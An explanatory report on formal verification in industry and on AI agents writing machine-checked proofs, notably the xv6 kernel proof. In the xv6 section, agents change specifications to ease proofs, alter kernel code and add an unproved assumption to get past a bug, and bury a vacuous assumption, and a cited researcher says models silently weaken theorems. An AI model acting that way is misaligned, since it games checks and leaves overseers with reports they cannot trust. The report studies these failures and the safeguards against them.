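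In another case, several reviews had missed a defect in an algorithm, and testing had taken months to find it. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and describing the algorithm in it, and the checker found the defect in seconds. The checker also showed that the fix the team had already reviewed did not work.

A model checker finds only violations of the rules it has been given. The lock manager's data structure had a defect that could stop it from making progress, and the checker missed it because nobody had given it a rule requiring progress. The method also doesn't predict slowdowns, such as those in which delayed requests make customers' programs retry and add to the load. Engineers asked how they could know that the code matched the checked design, and *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the 2015 version of the paper, answers that "we do not know".

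TLA+ also proved harder to learn than the early results suggested. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many engineers struggled with it once its use spread beyond the first teams. The early figure of two to three weeks probably reflects the kind of engineer who volunteers to learn a mathematical language, sometimes at weekends. Amazon has since developed P, a language in which engineers describe a design as programs that send each other messages.

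### Testing the code against a model

*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how Amazon checked ShardStore, new storage software for S3. The program had 44,048 lines of code, and its reference models had 450. The tests that compared the program with the models took another 8,422 lines, while ordinary tests took 19,540. Two specialists worked on the checks full-time for nine months, and a third joined them for three months.

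The checks stopped 16 defects from reaching customers, 14 in the product and two in the reference models. The set-up work comes to about 225 hours per product defect. Developers also found defects on their own machines, but nobody counted these.

One of the 14 shows why ordinary tests might have missed them. ShardStore marks the start of each block of data with two fixed bytes and puts the same random identifier at both ends. The random tests automatically found a case in which the second identifier ran over onto a new page and a crash erased that page. ShardStore then wrote another block there. The new block's fixed bytes happened to match the missing end of the old identifier, so the damaged block looked complete. The routine that frees disk space then kept the damaged block and discarded the good one.

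They also shortened the failing tests they found. In another case, the software reduced the first failing test from 61 operations and nine crashes to six operations and one crash, making it much easier for a person to understand.

Amazon went further with Cedar, a language for writing access policies. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1,673-line model of the language in Lean, with 5,714 lines of proof that the model has properties such as denying forbidden requests. The production code is in Rust, and Amazon compares it with the model on millions of random inputs every day. The proofs exposed four defects, and the random tests exposed 21.

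Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine defects that the random tests missed, which few such accounts do. The tests found 21 of the 30 known defects, and so at most 70% of all defects. Some of the missed defects involved malformed policies, which the test generator never produced. Another could make Cedar's policy checker run forever, but only on inputs too unusual to arise by chance. The team found it when they had to prove in Lean that the checker always finishes.

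### MongoDB's two attempts

*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes two ways MongoDB tried in 2020 to check code against TLA+ specifications. In the attempt that failed, the team wanted its database servers to log each change of state during tests, so that a model checker could confirm that the specification allowed the sequence. The team gave up after ten weeks of work, having checked only one randomized test and five of its 423 handwritten tests.

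The specification left out too much. It treated the election of a new leader as instantaneous and assumed there was never more than one, although the real servers can briefly have two. One randomized test produced 2,683 events, but the check stopped after four because of a difference the team already knew about. Logging alone took about a month to get right, because a server had to record its state before other servers could see the change, without disturbing the locks that kept its data consistent.

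Adding detail to the specification raised the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the time to check them from two seconds to 14 minutes. MongoDB had hoped that later specifications would take little work to connect once the tools existed, but the team concluded that each would take almost as much work as the first.

The other attempt covered roughly 1,000 lines of code that merge several people's changes to the same list. MongoDB was rewriting this code in a second language, and both versions had to give identical results. One engineer spent two weeks copying the rules into TLA+ and two more weeks writing a program that turned every case into a test. A list of three items allows 17 operations (three replacements, four insertions, six moves, three deletions and clearing the list), so three users making one change each gives 17³ = 4,913 tests.

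These tests covered all 86 branches of the merging code. The 36 handwritten tests had covered 18, and a fuzzer had covered 79 after about eight million runs. The model checker also found a combination of operations, missed in years of use and random testing, that made the existing code run forever. MongoDB responded by dropping one of the operations.

Others have since made log checking work. In 2023 Amazon built PObserve, which compares logs from tests and live systems with designs written in P. In the 2025 mailing-list thread *Andrés's question about TLA+ -> C compilation*, Davis pointed to work on the Confidential Consortium Framework, a Microsoft system, as the state of the art. MongoDB's failure therefore shows that log checking is hard to add to a large program when the specification is abstract. It doesn't show that the method is impractical everywhere.

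### Proving a critical component

Amazon's authorization engine, which decides whether to allow requests to more than 200 cloud services, handles a billion requests a second. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe a four-year project to replace it with a version proved correct. They wrote the new version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover, and translated it into Java. It has 2,751 lines of Dafny code and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. A full proof of one component like this is at the heavy end of what a company might do for part of a system.

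Specification, proof and writing the code took only a third of the effort. The translator took another third and testing took the rest. Testing was necessary because the proof could not show that the specification described the old engine correctly. Early tests found 13 differences between the two. The team then ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests and found seven more, all due to the specification. For example, the team had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs, which occasionally changed a decision. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, which is less than 12 days of traffic.

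Automatic proofs also needed maintenance. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, sometimes one unrelated to the change, and this delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team made the proofs more stable by spelling out more of the steps, which lengthened the proofs in one module from 300 lines to 1,100.

Microsoft has reduced the effort of checking each program by reusing specifications. Its Static Driver Verifier checks device drivers against standard rules for using Windows, such as releasing every lock they acquire, so the driver's author doesn't have to write a specification. Its EverParse tool takes a description of a data format and generates a parser (code that reads that format) and a proof. Firefox and the Linux kernel both use code from EverCrypt, a proved cryptographic library that Microsoft researchers helped to write, so the same proof work benefits both. Engineers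 at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, have used TLA+ to check the design of the Cosmos DB database.

### Is there a return on the investment?

At seL4's rate of $139,000 per person-year, the ShardStore checks cost about $243,000 to set up, or $17,000 for each of the 14 defects, though Amazon's specialists probably cost more per person-year. The checks paid for themselves if the average defect would have cost more in production than it cost to find, and if nothing cheaper would have caught it first. That seems likely for software that stores hundreds of petabytes, but not for a small company's website. Even at S3, a defect in one storage server would not usually lose a customer's data, because other servers hold copies. Bornholt and colleagues say that a crash that loses a server's data matters mainly because of the work needed to restore it.

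Savings from faster software are easier to measure. Amazon's new authorization engine is three times as fast as the old one, and a checked design let the Aurora database commit some transactions in one and a half network round trips instead of two. Engineers are more willing to try a risky optimization when they can check it. But a conventional rewrite of the ten-year-old authorization engine might also have made it faster, and nobody tried one for comparison.

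*Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (Woodcock et al., 2009), the best-known survey from outside these companies, covered 62 industrial projects. Participants reported that formal methods saved time on 35% of the projects and added time on 12%. They reported lower costs on 37% and higher costs on 7%. For over half the projects, they could not report an effect on either time or cost, but they said quality had improved on 92%. The participants had worked on the projects themselves, and people whose projects had failed were presumably less likely to take part.

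Tokeneer, an experiment paid for by the US National Security Agency, provides firmer figures. The British company Praxis rewrote part of a system that controls entry to a secure room, using a formal specification and automatic proofs of selected properties. The work took 260 person-days and produced 9,939 lines, or 38 lines per person-day across the whole project. That rate is near the top of the published range for Level C aviation software. The agency later published the code and documents, and outside researchers found only a handful of defects. Tokeneer shows that a skilled team can produce such software with an ordinary amount of effort, but no second team wrote the same program by conventional methods for comparison.

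None of these cases had a control group. Advocates of the methods wrote most of the accounts, and Brooker co-wrote both the 2014 and 2025 Amazon papers. Huang and colleagues had to rely on developers' own documents or interviews for many of the commercial systems in their survey. Failures are seldom published, though MongoDB reported one of its own alongside a success. These limitations leave only weak evidence that the methods save money overall, although the evidence that they find serious defects is strong.

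### Where the methods worked

The successful teams modelled parts of their systems that had stable, well-defined interfaces. Amazon started with the ShardStore components whose interfaces had settled, because models of the others would have needed constant changes. MongoDB's list-merging code had clear inputs and outputs, whereas its replication code was spread over tens of thousands of lines and ran many tasks at once.

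The ShardStore team also made the models part of everyday work. Amazon's specialists first wrote them in specialized languages, then switched to Rust, the language ShardStore is written in, because its developers would have to maintain them. The developers also use the models as simple stand-ins for real components in ordinary tests, so a model that falls out of date soon causes a test to fail. By 2021, people with no background in formal methods were the last to have edited 18% of the code for the models and checks.

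Tests can stop reaching the relevant code even when the model is up to date. After ShardStore gained a cache (a store of recently used data), its tests made the cache so large that they almost never had to look elsewhere for data. The tests therefore missed a defect in the code that fetches data missing from the cache. A human reviewer then noticed the defect, and Amazon now measures which code the tests reach.

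### What AI changes

Brooker and Desai expected AI assistants to make these methods easier to adopt by helping developers write models and specifications. EVIDENT, the filter for warnings about Android drivers, already uses a language model to set up problems for a conventional analyzer to prove.

AI should reduce some kinds of effort more than others. MongoDB's engineer spent about 40 hours copying C++ rules into TLA+ by hand, and the model checker repeatedly caught copying mistakes. An AI system could do much of this work, and the checker would catch many of its mistakes too. Learning TLA+ would also be less of an obstacle if engineers only had to read a specification rather than write one.

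MongoDB's other attempt failed over decisions that would be harder to delegate to an AI system. Whenever the code and the specification disagreed, the team could correct the code, change the specification, avoid the situation in tests, or adjust the logs to hide the difference. All four make the check pass, but every option except correcting the code can hide a real defect. Someone who knows what the system is supposed to do still has to choose between them, even when an AI system proposes the change.

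## How far has AI reduced the cost of proof?

In 2026, two researchers working with AI agents proved a small operating-system kernel correct with at most about 0.6 person-years of human effort. The proof of seL4, a kernel of similar size, took 20.5 person-years. The two proofs cover different things, so the size of the reduction in effort is uncertain. The reduction also varies by task. Agents can now write most of the proofs that experts set up for them, but experts still have to decide what to prove and how to break it into parts.

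### Proving xv6

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system written for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they proved its kernel, 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in 102 days. Agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq for the project.

The main theorem restricts what the system can print. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. This must hold however the work of the eight processor cores interleaves, whenever an interrupt arrives, and after any power failure. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system prints anything, or that one program can't learn another's secrets.

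The proof covers the compiled machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, but it has to account for every change the compiler made. In one place the C code in effect divides by 360. The compiler had replaced the division with a shift and a multiplication by a 64-bit constant, and an agent had to prove that this gives the right answer, which it does only because the number being divided is always a multiple of 360.

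Proofs are much harder for software that runs on several cores, because the cores can interfere with each other, just as two servers can sell the same airline seat. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic, because considering every possible order of the cores' steps across a whole kernel would be hopeless. In this logic, code may use a piece of memory only if its proof "owns" that memory. If several cores share a counter, for example, a lock owns the counter until a core acquires the lock. That core then owns the counter until it releases the lock. The proof of each function can therefore ignore what the other cores are doing.

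This bookkeeping also exposes defects. Two of xv6's routines sent text to the serial port, and each checked that the port's queue had room before writing to it. The proof of each routine worked separately, but the two could not be combined because both routines needed to own the same queue. The routines did not share a lock, so both could check the queue when it had one free space left, then both write to it and overflow it. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, including this one, and two more in the hardware model and its tools.

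### What the researchers did themselves

Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked out the overall method in detail and spent much of their time designing the intermediate layers and specifications. They ran up to eight sessions at once and typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Most prompts were simple requests, such as to finish the proof of a named function. In the longer ones, they told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed.

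Agents were poor at choosing abstractions. For the file system, they described every function in terms of the bytes in disk blocks, and the specifications became too long and fragile to finish. After the researchers made them describe files and directories instead, the agents completed the proofs. People also had to work out the invariants for concurrent code and which functions owned which memory. Once a function had a clear specification, agents usually proved it with little supervision.

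The layout of the project helped keep agents on task. At first, a single file held a function's specification, proof and supporting definitions, and agents sometimes changed the specification to make the proof easier. The researchers then put the three in separate files, which made it clear which files an agent working on a proof should leave alone.

When a goal was vague, an agent could spend days adding definitions and lemmas without getting closer to a proof. One agent, which had to prove that no user program could corrupt the kernel, began working through all the instructions and memory contents such a program might have. Another was verifying the function that allocates file records on disk. It missed a bug there and worked around the difficulty by changing the kernel's code and adding an unproved assumption.

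Kaashoek and Zeldovich concluded that in each of these cases they had not fully understood the problem themselves. They stopped the agent, threw away its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each.

Adding agents sometimes helped. One agent spent about two days revising its plan for adapting a proof to a more realistic model of memory, and kept finding new problems. The researchers had two other agents review the plan. After about ten rounds of review in a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in about two hours.

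Agents also made it practical to attempt proofs that were expected to fail. When the researchers were unsure of a specification, they sometimes had an agent try to prove it, because the point where the proof broke down showed them what to fix. Few teams could afford to use human proof engineers this way.

### What it cost

The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the project also rented several large virtual machines. If both researchers worked all 102 days, they put in 0.56 person-years, which would cost about $78,000 at seL4's rate of $139,000 per person-year. Senior researchers at MIT presumably cost more than that rate.

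The subscription price understates what the AI work would cost a company that paid by usage. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and an agent resends its whole conversation history with each request. The project's records show 174.3 billion tokens of input, nearly all of it repeated, and 235 million of output. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts and costs for Claude Opus 4.8 that imply prices of about $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for repeated input and $25 for output. At those prices, the xv6 project would have cost roughly $100,000. This estimate is rough, since the project used several models and about 9% of its session records are missing, but it suggests that the AI could have cost as much as the people.

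Labour and AI together cost about $12 per line of code with AI subscriptions, or $27 at metered prices, compared with about $327 a line for the proof of seL4.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Elapsed time | about 4 years | 102 days |
| Human effort on the proof | 20.5 person-years | at most 0.6 person-years |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.27 million |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 190 |
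| Defects found in the code by the proof | 144 | 11 |

xv6 already existed, so the project has no writing effort of its own to compare. If writing xv6 took as long per line as writing seL4, it took about 1.7 person-years, and the checking-to-writing ratio for the proof is about 0.3. For seL4 it was 9.3. A ratio of 0.3 is at the bottom of the range for ordinary commercial software, which gets far weaker assurance from its checking.

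### Why the comparison with seL4 is rough

Several things made the xv6 proof easier. Its theorem covers only the kernel's internal rules and the output of a few shell commands, whereas seL4's proof covers that kernel's full specification. The seL4 team spent 9 of its 20.5 person-years on reusable tools and libraries, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from Iris, an established Rocq library for separation logic, and an official model of the processor. They still had to build their own framework on top of these, and the 102 days include that work.

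The researchers were also unusually well qualified. They had worked on several verified file systems, and Kaashoek co-wrote xv6. A team without that experience might not have noticed that an agent was making no progress, or known what to tell it.

In other ways, xv6 was harder to verify. Unlike seL4's original proof, the xv6 proof covers machine code, several cores, interrupts in the middle of kernel work, a disk that writes directly to memory, and a file system that survives power failures. Nobody had designed xv6 to be proved, and the researchers left its code unchanged apart from bug fixes and a few small changes.

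The numbers of defects are not comparable either. seL4 was new when its proof began, while students had already been using and modifying xv6.

The best comparison would have the same two experts prove the same kernel without agents, but nobody has tried that. Even if differences between the projects account for a factor of five, human effort per line would still have fallen by more than 80%.

The proof's length is also misleading. Only 725,000 of the agents' lines are about the kernel itself, or 109 per line of code. The rest cover the hardware, the user programs and the general method. Agents also spell out steps that a person would leave to an automatic search, because this makes the proof faster to check. When an agent later translated the whole development from Rocq to Lean, the result was about half as long. The link between proof length and effort in the seL4 projects is therefore unlikely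 to hold when agents write the proof.

### Proving theorems that people have already stated

Other researchers have tested AI on theorems from existing projects. These tests measure proof writing more precisely than the xv6 project does, but they leave out choosing abstractions and invariants, which took much of the xv6 researchers' attention.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained on 26,000 theorems from seL4 and tested on others. The model suggests next steps in a proof, and Isabelle tries them. Other tools discard any step that leads to a false statement or a proof state already reached. For one theorem about machine arithmetic, this left about a quarter of 8,445 suggested steps worth exploring. If the search fails, an older automatic prover called Sledgehammer attempts what remains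 unproved.

The system proved 77.6% of the theorems. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%, and two earlier AI systems, which used models that are now well out of date, proved 7.8% and 5.6%. The system also proved about 70% of the theorems in parts of seL4 that were entirely absent from its training data.

Most of its successes were short proofs, however. The theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, and it proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. He et al. estimate that the system saves 79.8% of human effort, but their formula gives a one-line proof the same weight as a fifty-line proof. The 36.2% figure is probably closer to the work saved, though it may still be too high if the remaining lines are the hardest to write.

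Larger general-purpose models do better. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026), researchers deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, the library behind the xv6 proof, but kept the statements. Claude Opus 4.7, working as an agent, proved all of them again in about 380 hours, an average of 321 seconds each. It proved 79% of them on the first attempt, and the hardest took nearly five hours. It also proved all 217 lemmas about parts of the Rust programming language's standard library, and all 318 in a collection where an earlier AI system had proved about one in eight.

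The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues blocked the agent's access to the internet and the project's history, and found that all but the most trivial of its proofs differed from the originals. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had proved in Lean, though corresponding results had been proved in Rocq. It therefore probably didn't just recall the proofs, but it may still have benefited from familiarity with the library.

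Results are lower on less familiar code. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 280 difficult statements about C programs and Linux kernel functions. Its system proved 60% of them, at about half the cost of the previous best system, which proved 47%. Some of the statements may be false, so the system may have proved more than 60% of the provable ones.

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between single functions and whole projects. Its system proved up to 100% of the statements in tests built from single functions, but only 60.5% in Vero, which uses whole code repositories. In the xv6 project, by contrast, people could rewrite a specification or fix the code when a proof failed.

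### The price of a proof

Xu and colleagues estimate that using AI to prove everything in seL4 would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The lower figure covers the roughly 70,000 goals in the current proofs, and the higher one covers the 140,000 distinct goals in the project's whole history. Both assume $12.60 per goal, the average for one agent, AxProverBase, on several benchmarks. By 2014 people had spent 29 person-years on seL4's proofs, or about $4 million at the project's own rate.

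The estimate is already out of date, because Xu and colleagues report much lower prices for their own agent. With GPT 5.5, the agent proved 97.7% of a set of goals from real C programs, at $1.50 per successful proof. On a harder set, it proved 89.2% at $3.90 per successful proof. At these prices, proving seL4's goals would cost between about $100,000 and $550,000. This range excludes failed attempts and the work people must do to state the goals.

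Some of the saving comes from the design of the agent rather than the model. Most agents edit a proof as a text file, then query the proof assistant for what remains to be proved at a particular line. Each edit shifts the lines below it, so the agent has to keep finding its place. Xu and colleagues instead have the model edit the proof as a tree, in which each step shows the goals that remain. On problems that both agents could solve, a text-editing agent from Amazon cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much as theirs with the same model, even after an adjustment for repeated input.

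Yao and colleagues' system sends some easy proof goals to ordinary automation, which needs no language model, and spends more on the few that need insight. It cost up to 30.9% less than the strongest competing system.

| Study | Statements to prove | Share proved | Average per successful proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | seL4 theorems | 77.6% | 139 minutes |
| Kan and colleagues | Iris lemmas | 100% | 321 seconds |
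| Xu and colleagues | Goals from real C programs | 97.7% | $1.50 |
| Xu and colleagues | Harder goals from verified programs | 89.2% | $3.90 |
| Afonso and colleagues | Difficult goals from C and Linux code | 60% | unknown |
| Yao and colleagues | Goals from whole repositories | 60.5% | unknown |

The average of 139 minutes is high because a few theorems took very long. The system found 58% of its proofs within ten minutes.

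### Why proof suits AI

A proof assistant rejects every invalid step, so a wrong guess by an AI system wastes some time but can't make a false theorem pass. Nobody has to read the proof, but people do have to check that the theorem is the right one and that nobody has added an extra assumption. At 200 lines an hour, reading the agents' 1.27 million lines for xv6 would take about 6,300 hours, or 3.5 person-years, which is six times the human effort of the whole project. Rebuilding and checking everything takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

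An agent can also use a rejection to decide what to try next. In an example from Afonso and colleagues, an agent had to prove that every number in an array, up to and including position *i*, fits in 32 bits. It already had one fact covering all positions before *i* and another covering *i* itself. It first tried to apply the fact about earlier positions to every position. Rocq rejected this and showed that the agent still had to prove the position came before *i*. The agent then split the proof into two cases and finished it. An agent can repeat this cycle hundreds of times without involving anyone, whereas a programmer whose code goes to a human reviewer has to wait for each answer.

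Slow proof checking can limit progress. In the xv6 project, agents spent a substantial part of their running time waiting for Rocq to check proofs, and the researchers kept assigning agents to make slow proofs faster.

### Keeping a proof up to date

Proofs of machine code are especially fragile, because even a small change to the source can move instructions and addresses throughout the program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6. The median of the 25 updates they could measure took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, because a new check in the code changed what a function was supposed to do. Together, the 25 updates used 1.8% of the project's agent time. The researchers doubt that human proof engineers would want to repair so many proofs after every recompilation, so agents have made a stronger kind of proof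 practical as well as reducing the effort.

For seL4, even a small local optimization took people two or three days of proof repair. But the changes to xv6 were mostly bug fixes and small features, and most of the proof repairs were mechanical. Nobody has reported what agents would need for a change like seL4's new scheduling method, which took people nine months to prove.

Changes to specifications and invariants were the slowest part of the xv6 project, since they can affect many existing proofs. Each attempt took about an hour and often revealed only one new problem. Agents were also worse at revising old proofs than at writing new ones, and tended to return to the previous design unless the researchers supervised them closely.

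Still, easier proof repair weakens the old objection that nobody would keep re-proving a program that keeps changing. It also makes some changes safer. One of xv6's bugs could leave a deleted file's record allocated on disk until the next reboot. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a fix but hesitated to use it because it worked differently from the rest of the file system and might have broken something else. Once they had a proof of the kernel with the fix, they added the fix to the main version of xv6.

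## Who checks that the right thing was proved?

People still have to check that the right thing was proved. A proof assistant confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but it can't check whether the theorem describes what users need or whether the assumptions hold on a real machine. For the xv6 kernel, people have to check 4,627 lines of definitions and a 21,212-line model of the processor, but not the 1.27 million lines of proof. Researchers who have searched proved software for defects have found them mainly in the specifications and in the unproved code around the proved part.

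### Sorting with an empty list

Suppose a team asks an AI system for a proved sorting function, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. The proof is trivial, and the proof assistant accepts it. Adding requirements one at a time rules out some wrong programs but lets others through:

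| Requirement added | Wrong program that meets all requirements so far | Its output for 3, 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Return an empty list | nothing |
| Same length as the input | Return zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Only values from the input | Repeat the first value | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Every value from the input | Remove duplicates, sort, then pad with the smallest value | 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Each value as often as in the input | None | |

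The last requirement implies the three before it, so the finished specification needs only that requirement and ascending order. It still sets no limit on running time, so a function that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would satisfy it.

A weak specification does little harm when a competent person writes the code, because a programmer who means to sort a list would never return an empty one, even if the specification allowed it. A weak specification is riskier when the code comes from an AI agent whose goal is to get a proof accepted.

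The main xv6 theorem has a similar gap, since a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can rule this out by starting the system and typing a command.

### Defects in proved software

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the supporting tools and the "shim layer", the code that connects the proved part to the rest of the computer, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Faria's *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). The researchers searched the proved protocols for more than eight months and found no bugs.

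MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. For example, a specification may allow a server to carry out the same request twice. If a customer's computer gets no reply to "withdraw $100" and sends the request again, the server could then withdraw a total of $200 and still meet its specification.

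Tests of compilers gave a similar result. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years feeding randomly generated programs to compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, silently produced wrong code for some valid program. Regehr, who worked on the study, recalls that they found some problems in CompCert but no code-generation bugs in its latest version at the time. The problems were in parts the proof did not cover.

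These results are good evidence that proofs work where they apply. They also suggest that testing should concentrate on the boundary between what a proof covers and what it doesn't.

Errors in a hardware model can be harder to notice than errors in code. If the model allows behaviour that real hardware doesn't, a proof may fail and someone will investigate. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich couldn't finish a proof about memory for xv6, they found that the official model of the processor wrongly let one core restore a memory mapping that another core had just removed.

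If the hardware model rules out something that real hardware can do, the proof succeeds without warning. The first xv6 disk model completed requests in the order the kernel sent them, but the emulated disk that xv6 runs on can complete them in a different order. The proof of the disk driver relied on this model until tests revealed the difference.

### Three warnings from xv6

While verifying xv6, AI agents proved a theorem about crashes that showed almost nothing. It was supposed to establish that the file system stays consistent after a power failure, whatever the system was doing at the time. But it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, not the disk as the failure had left it. An agent had noted this assumption in a design document, in a long list of minor details that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent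 whether all the project's tasks were complete, expecting it to answer yes.

A theorem like this is called vacuous, meaning it is true only because its assumptions exclude the cases that matter. The researchers later proved a version that starts from the disk as the failure left it.

The other two warnings came from the agent that changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get past a bug. The researchers noticed the changed code because agents had no permission to change the official copy of xv6. The assumption appeared in an automatic report of every axiom (a statement that Rocq accepts without proof) that the main theorem depends on.

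Both safeguards take little human effort, and producing the list of axioms takes about 17 minutes of computer time. But neither would have caught the vacuous theorem, which needed no new axiom and left the kernel unchanged, so someone had to read its assumptions to find the problem.

Agents can also weaken the theorem itself. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, zoep (2026), a verification researcher who used an agent to prove part of a compiler correct, warns that models sometimes do this silently to make a proof easier. Keeping a copy of the theorem that the agent can't edit prevents this, but it helps only if the original was right.

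### How much is left to read

At 200 lines an hour, checking what the two kernel proofs depend on would take:

| Definitions | Lines | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| xv6: what may appear on the screen | 1,591 | 8 |
| xv6: disk, serial ports and interrupt controller | 1,797 | 9 |
| xv6: memory, power failures and initial disk | 1,239 | 6 |
| xv6: processor | 21,212 | 106 |
| seL4: abstract specification | 4,900 | 25 |

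The true times are probably longer, since formulas are denser than most code. Even at the assumed rate, reading the xv6 definitions would take 129 hours, compared with 33 hours to read the kernel's own 6,657 lines once. For a single small program, a proof gives much stronger assurance but doesn't reduce the amount of reading.

Reading the specification becomes worthwhile when several projects share the work. RISC-V International, the organization behind the processor design, publishes the processor model, so other projects can use and correct it. A second kernel for the same machine could reuse everything except the 1,591 lines about the screen. That section is short partly because it covers only a few shell commands.

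seL4's specification covers the whole kernel and is longer. It is a third the size of the C code only in Isabelle's notation, and 56% as long as the C that Klein and colleagues actually wrote.

Nobody has to check most of the other specifications. The xv6 project has 85,030 lines of specifications for individual functions, which would take 425 hours to read. If one is too weak, the proof of a function that relies on it will fail. If the main theorem still holds, the weakness doesn't affect it.

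The trusted base also includes software. For xv6, that software is Rocq's proof checker, the tool that translates the processor model into Rocq, and a script that copies the compiled kernel into Rocq. The original seL4 proof assumed that more was correct, including the start-up code, 600 lines of assembly code and the handling of processor caches. The seL4 team relied on ordinary testing for some of these.

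### Ways to check a specification

Reviewers find only about half of the defects in code and are unlikely to do better with formulas, so other checks are needed. Testing is the most direct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 short programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, then checked whether their model allowed each result. They found 35 discrepancies. Most didn't matter to xv6, but the tests exposed the disk error and showed that processor cores can see changes to memory in different orders, which the first model had ruled out. Agents wrote the 12,065 lines of assembly code for the tests. Correcting the model afterwards took more work than writing the tests, because it meant redoing proofs.

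Another check is to prove something that should follow from the specification. For sorting, someone could try to prove that 1, 2, 3 is the only valid result for 3, 1, 2. If the specification requires only ascending order, the attempt fails, because an empty list is also valid. The choice of consequence matters. Sorting twice should give the same result as sorting once, but a function that always returns an empty list also has this property.

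For xv6, the consequence to be proved was that typing `echo hello world` produces the right output. The attempt showed that several specifications of the kernel's services were too weak. Each round of corrections took about an hour and often revealed only one problem. Work on the proof of seL4's C code led the team to extend the specifications with limits that users needed to know about, such as the largest identifier for an address space.

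An old program can also serve as the specification for a new one. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes definitions and theorem statements written in Rocq and generates the condition that a correct Lean translation must meet. People review the tool once instead of every translation. AI systems translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook and proved the translations correct. People spent about 15 hours on six difficult statements, not counting the time to build the tool, and the AI systems then finished the rest.

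Even here, the obvious definition of "equivalent" was too weak. Under it, any true statement would have counted as a translation of any other, so "True" could have replaced a theorem that a compiler is correct. Theorem Labs therefore required the parts of each statement to correspond as well. Comparison with an old program also preserves that program's mistakes, and it doesn't help when there isn't one. Amazon used live requests in a similar way to find errors in the specification of its authorization engine.

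AI systems can also write and review specifications, but the result depends on what they work from. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a C compiler written by Claude. One function checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 letters or symbols. The letter "n" is not among them, so the function wrongly rejects the keyword `nullptr`. When Claude wrote a specification from this function's code, it copied the mistake. A specification based on how the rest of the compiler used the function avoided the mistake and so exposed the bug.

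Ding and colleagues applied this second approach to several AI-written systems of up to 143,000 lines and found 522 new bugs, in at most two days per system. The developers had already tested these systems, in some cases with reviews by several AI agents. The method uses a language model's reasoning instead of a proof, so it can miss defects, but it reports a bug only after a test has triggered it.

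People may still notice odd behaviour even when a program's code makes it look intentional. In xv6, the command `kill(0)` marked an unused process slot as killed, so the next process to use that slot died as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules, and the code could have been proved to meet a specification that described this behaviour. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the bug because the specification looked strange when they wrote it down.

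### Is there a specification worth writing?

Critics argue that most software has no complete, stable specification to prove it against. A booking website may change every week, and its owners often learn what they want by watching customers use it. Ding and colleagues add that developers often don't understand AI-written code well enough to specify each function. Antithesis, a company that sells testing, makes a related objection in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*. Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent, has a formal specification, but it covers only the core of the method, and programmers make mistakes in the rest. Antithesis still credits the specification with preventing a huge number of bugs.

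The other view is that some useful properties don't depend on what a program is for. Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and essentially the same definition applies to a game and a payroll system. Isolation means that one program can't interfere with another. The xv6 proof shows that no user program can corrupt the kernel, whatever instructions that program contains, so nobody has to specify the user programs. Klein and colleagues likewise proved that seL4 never follows a null pointer or gets stuck in an endless loop.

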